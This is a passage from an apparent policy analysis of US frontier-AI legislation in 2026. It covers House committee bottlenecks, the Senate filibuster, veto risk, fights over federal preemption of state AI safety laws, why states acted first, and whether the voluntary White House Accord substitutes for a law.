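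These examples suggest that the burden a bill places on companies affects its chances at least as much as its connection with AGI, but they are too few to settle the question. A researcher could use American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, which lists cosponsors and status, to sort bills by burden and connection with AGI, then compare burdensome bills only with each other. Cosponsor counts would still be an imperfect guide to a bill's chances, because members often cosponsor bills to please a colleague, and leaders can bring a bill with few cosponsors to a vote.

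### Where bills stop

The first obstacle is the committee system. Each House committee has authority over particular subjects, so a bill that covers several subjects may have to go through several committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight. Its drafters therefore split it into smaller bills, and the House Science Committee approved its share in July. By mid-September, none of the bills had reached the floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

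The split made it easier to pass the uncontroversial parts, such as research and education, but it left the most important part by itself. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. He thought the House could then recombine the pieces into one bill and vote on it in December.

Some Democrats want a select committee on AI, which could bring the subject together in one place. Whether it would speed up legislation depends on the powers the House gives it. Most select committees can hold hearings and make recommendations but cannot send a bill to the floor, so a committee of that kind could add a step without removing any. But in 2002 the House gave a select committee the power to combine other committees' work on a bill to create the Department of Homeland Security. The House passed the bill about a month after its introduction,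 and President Bush signed it four months later.

Incoming committee chairs therefore have the most to lose from a select committee strong enough to be useful. Their resistance doesn't depend on their views on AGI. Even a chair who expects it in 2028 may believe that their own committee, with its experienced staff, would write the best law. In October, Hakeem Jeffries had declined to rule out a select committee. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer had not said whether he supported a joint committee.

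The next obstacle is getting time on the House floor. In late November Obernolte still hoped that the House would pass a bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Republicans can decide what reaches the floor until then, but the change of majority means that Trahan can expect a friendlier House if she waits. This may be why she felt able to revise the bill without Obernolte. She will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and a Republican co-author would help her win them.

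Because of the filibuster, a Senate majority is not enough. The Ratepayer Protection Act had almost unanimous support in the House, but Democrats blocked it in the Senate on a 57 to 43 vote, when it needed 60. If such a mild bill could fail there, a law with fines of $1 million a day will need support from a number of Republicans, and losing only a few of them could stop it.

Hawley and Blumenthal's proposals have had cross-party backing from the start but have never received a floor vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes the two senators pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September. That month, the Democrat Sam Liccardo said he had not yet "seen a serious AI bill come to the floor".

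Even a bill that passed both chambers would face Trump's veto. When the Senate talks became public in September, he said that the government already had the authority it needed over technology companies. A sponsor can try to avoid a veto by adding an AI law to the annual defence bill, which a president has strong reasons to sign. Trump vetoed the defence bill anyway in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days, the only override of his first term. But party leaders and the heads of the defence committees largely decide what goes into that bill, and in late 2026 restrictions on chip exports had priority.

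### The fight over state laws

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters want companies to follow one national standard instead of 50 state ones. Opponents fear that Congress will override the states' rules and replace them with little or nothing.

The first attempt to block state AI regulation came in 2025, when Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The moratorium came with no federal safety rules for frontier models. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposition was weaker than that vote suggests, because Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise had collapsed and the moratorium had no chance of surviving.

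Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, using the annual defence bill, and failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The defence bill became law without preemption and created the Pentagon's committee on AGI.

Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 telling the Commerce Department to withhold some of the money in a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states with AI laws that the department considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, but the threat of losing money can discourage a legislature from passing one.

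The White House also put direct pressure on Utah, a Republican state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had written a bill that would make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia won a Republican primary against a sitting state senator four months later, with 69.5% of the vote. Voters may have had many reasons for choosing him, but opposing the White House on AI did not prevent him from winning.

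The Great American AI Act was the first major attempt to block state AI laws that offered federal safety rules in exchange. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on how developers build AI models, while states could still regulate how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists a California law on disclosing training data among those the draft would displace. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

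Critics attacked this part within hours. Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but thought its preemption made it harmful overall.

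Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends partly on timelines, because AGI is much more likely to arrive during a three-year freeze if timelines are short. Someone who expects AGI soon therefore has more to lose if the federal rules are weak, since states could not strengthen them in time. They also have more to gain if the federal rules are strong, because a state cannot order classified tests or stop a model nationwide.

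The July version of the FRONTIER Act narrowed preemption to the subjects the bill covered: transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. But Trahan's summary listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws to be preempted, and mentioned no expiry date for preemption. The bill would give large developers a year after enactment to publish a safety plan and arrange an audit. If preemption began immediately, California's rules on safety plans could lapse months before the federal ones took effect.

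Trahan's November revision would preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. Lawyers call this a floor, whereas the earlier versions set a ceiling. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its upcoming 72-hour deadline under a floor but not under a ceiling.

A federal floor protects the states' freedom to respond to new dangers, but it takes away much of what companies hoped to get from a federal law, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. The change may win Democratic votes and lose Republican ones, which is probably one reason Obernolte had not signed on. Preemption was the main thing Democrats could offer in return for binding safety rules, so if Trahan gives it up, she will have to find something else that Republicans and the president want.

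### Why states moved first

Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois. These legislatures have no equivalent of the U.S. Senate filibuster, so a bill's supporters could focus on persuading the governor and moderate Democrats. In Congress, the same bill needed votes from both parties and the signature of a president who opposed new rules.

States could also copy one another. New York amended its law to match California's, and each new state that used similar wording added little to companies' costs. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should be required to adopt and publish safety plans. Leading companies had already published such plans voluntarily, so it was hard for them to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet.

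By 2026 some of those companies supported state laws. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and AI safety groups all backed Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI said that it wanted state laws to converge with emerging national standards. The article also reports that the AI text in SB 315 first appeared in February 2026 as a different bill, SB 3261. Illinois therefore took about five months to turn that text into law.

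State legislators could pass these laws without expecting AGI sooner than members of Congress did, because they had fewer people to persuade and chose duties that companies could accept. A law that let a governor stop a model would have been harder to pass, and New York's retreat from its ban on dangerous releases suggests that it might have failed.

More states may pass AI laws. After the midterms, Democrats hold 30 governorships and have full control of six additional states. If those states pass laws like California's, companies may object less to a federal minimum standard because they will already be meeting its main requirements. If the states choose conflicting rules, companies will have a stronger case for a federal law that stops states from setting stricter ones. Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill* suggests that some people in the administration may be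 content to have no rules at all, federal or state. The White House's actions in Utah are consistent with this, but also with a sincere preference for one national standard.

### Whether the White House Accord replaces a law

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement known as the White House Accord. It calls for an outside auditor, internal controls and a committee of each company's board. Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force to oversee the effort and in early October named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead it. The deadline for the auditors is 31 December, so as of 4 December nobody could judge how independent they would be.

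Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which means that no official can fine a company for ignoring it. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Adam Schiff rejected this approach in October because of the competition between companies. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, in Common Dreams, adds a financial reason for doubt. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years and cannot cancel about 80% of it, so keeping a promise to pause would be very expensive.

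The Accord has limited legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it could act against a company that falsely claimed in public to have an independent auditor. But a company that released a dangerous model without making false claims about safety would not be punished this way.

One can also reasonably argue that the Accord prepares for legislation. The FRONTIER Act depends on private verifiers, and hardly any organisation has experience checking whether a frontier model is safe. Auditors who start work under the Accord could develop methods and train staff before a law requires audits. Companies that already pay for an audit would have less reason to oppose a bill that makes their competitors pay for one.

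Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily published safety plans in 2023, and about two years later California required large developers to have such plans. Seven leading companies also made voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House in July 2023, but more than three years later Congress has not made them law.

So far the Accord seems to be working mainly as a substitute for federal legislation, because Trump presents voluntary commitments as an alternative to new rules. The companies have not treated it that way. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* reports that OpenAI urged congressional offices on 9 September to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". Anthropic was circulating its draft bill weeks after it signed the Accord.

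The auditors' first reports will give better evidence. If the companies publish them, including the unfavourable findings, members of Congress will have something concrete to write into a bill. If the auditors report only to the companies or to Clayton, legislators will learn little and find it harder to tell whether a law is still necessary.
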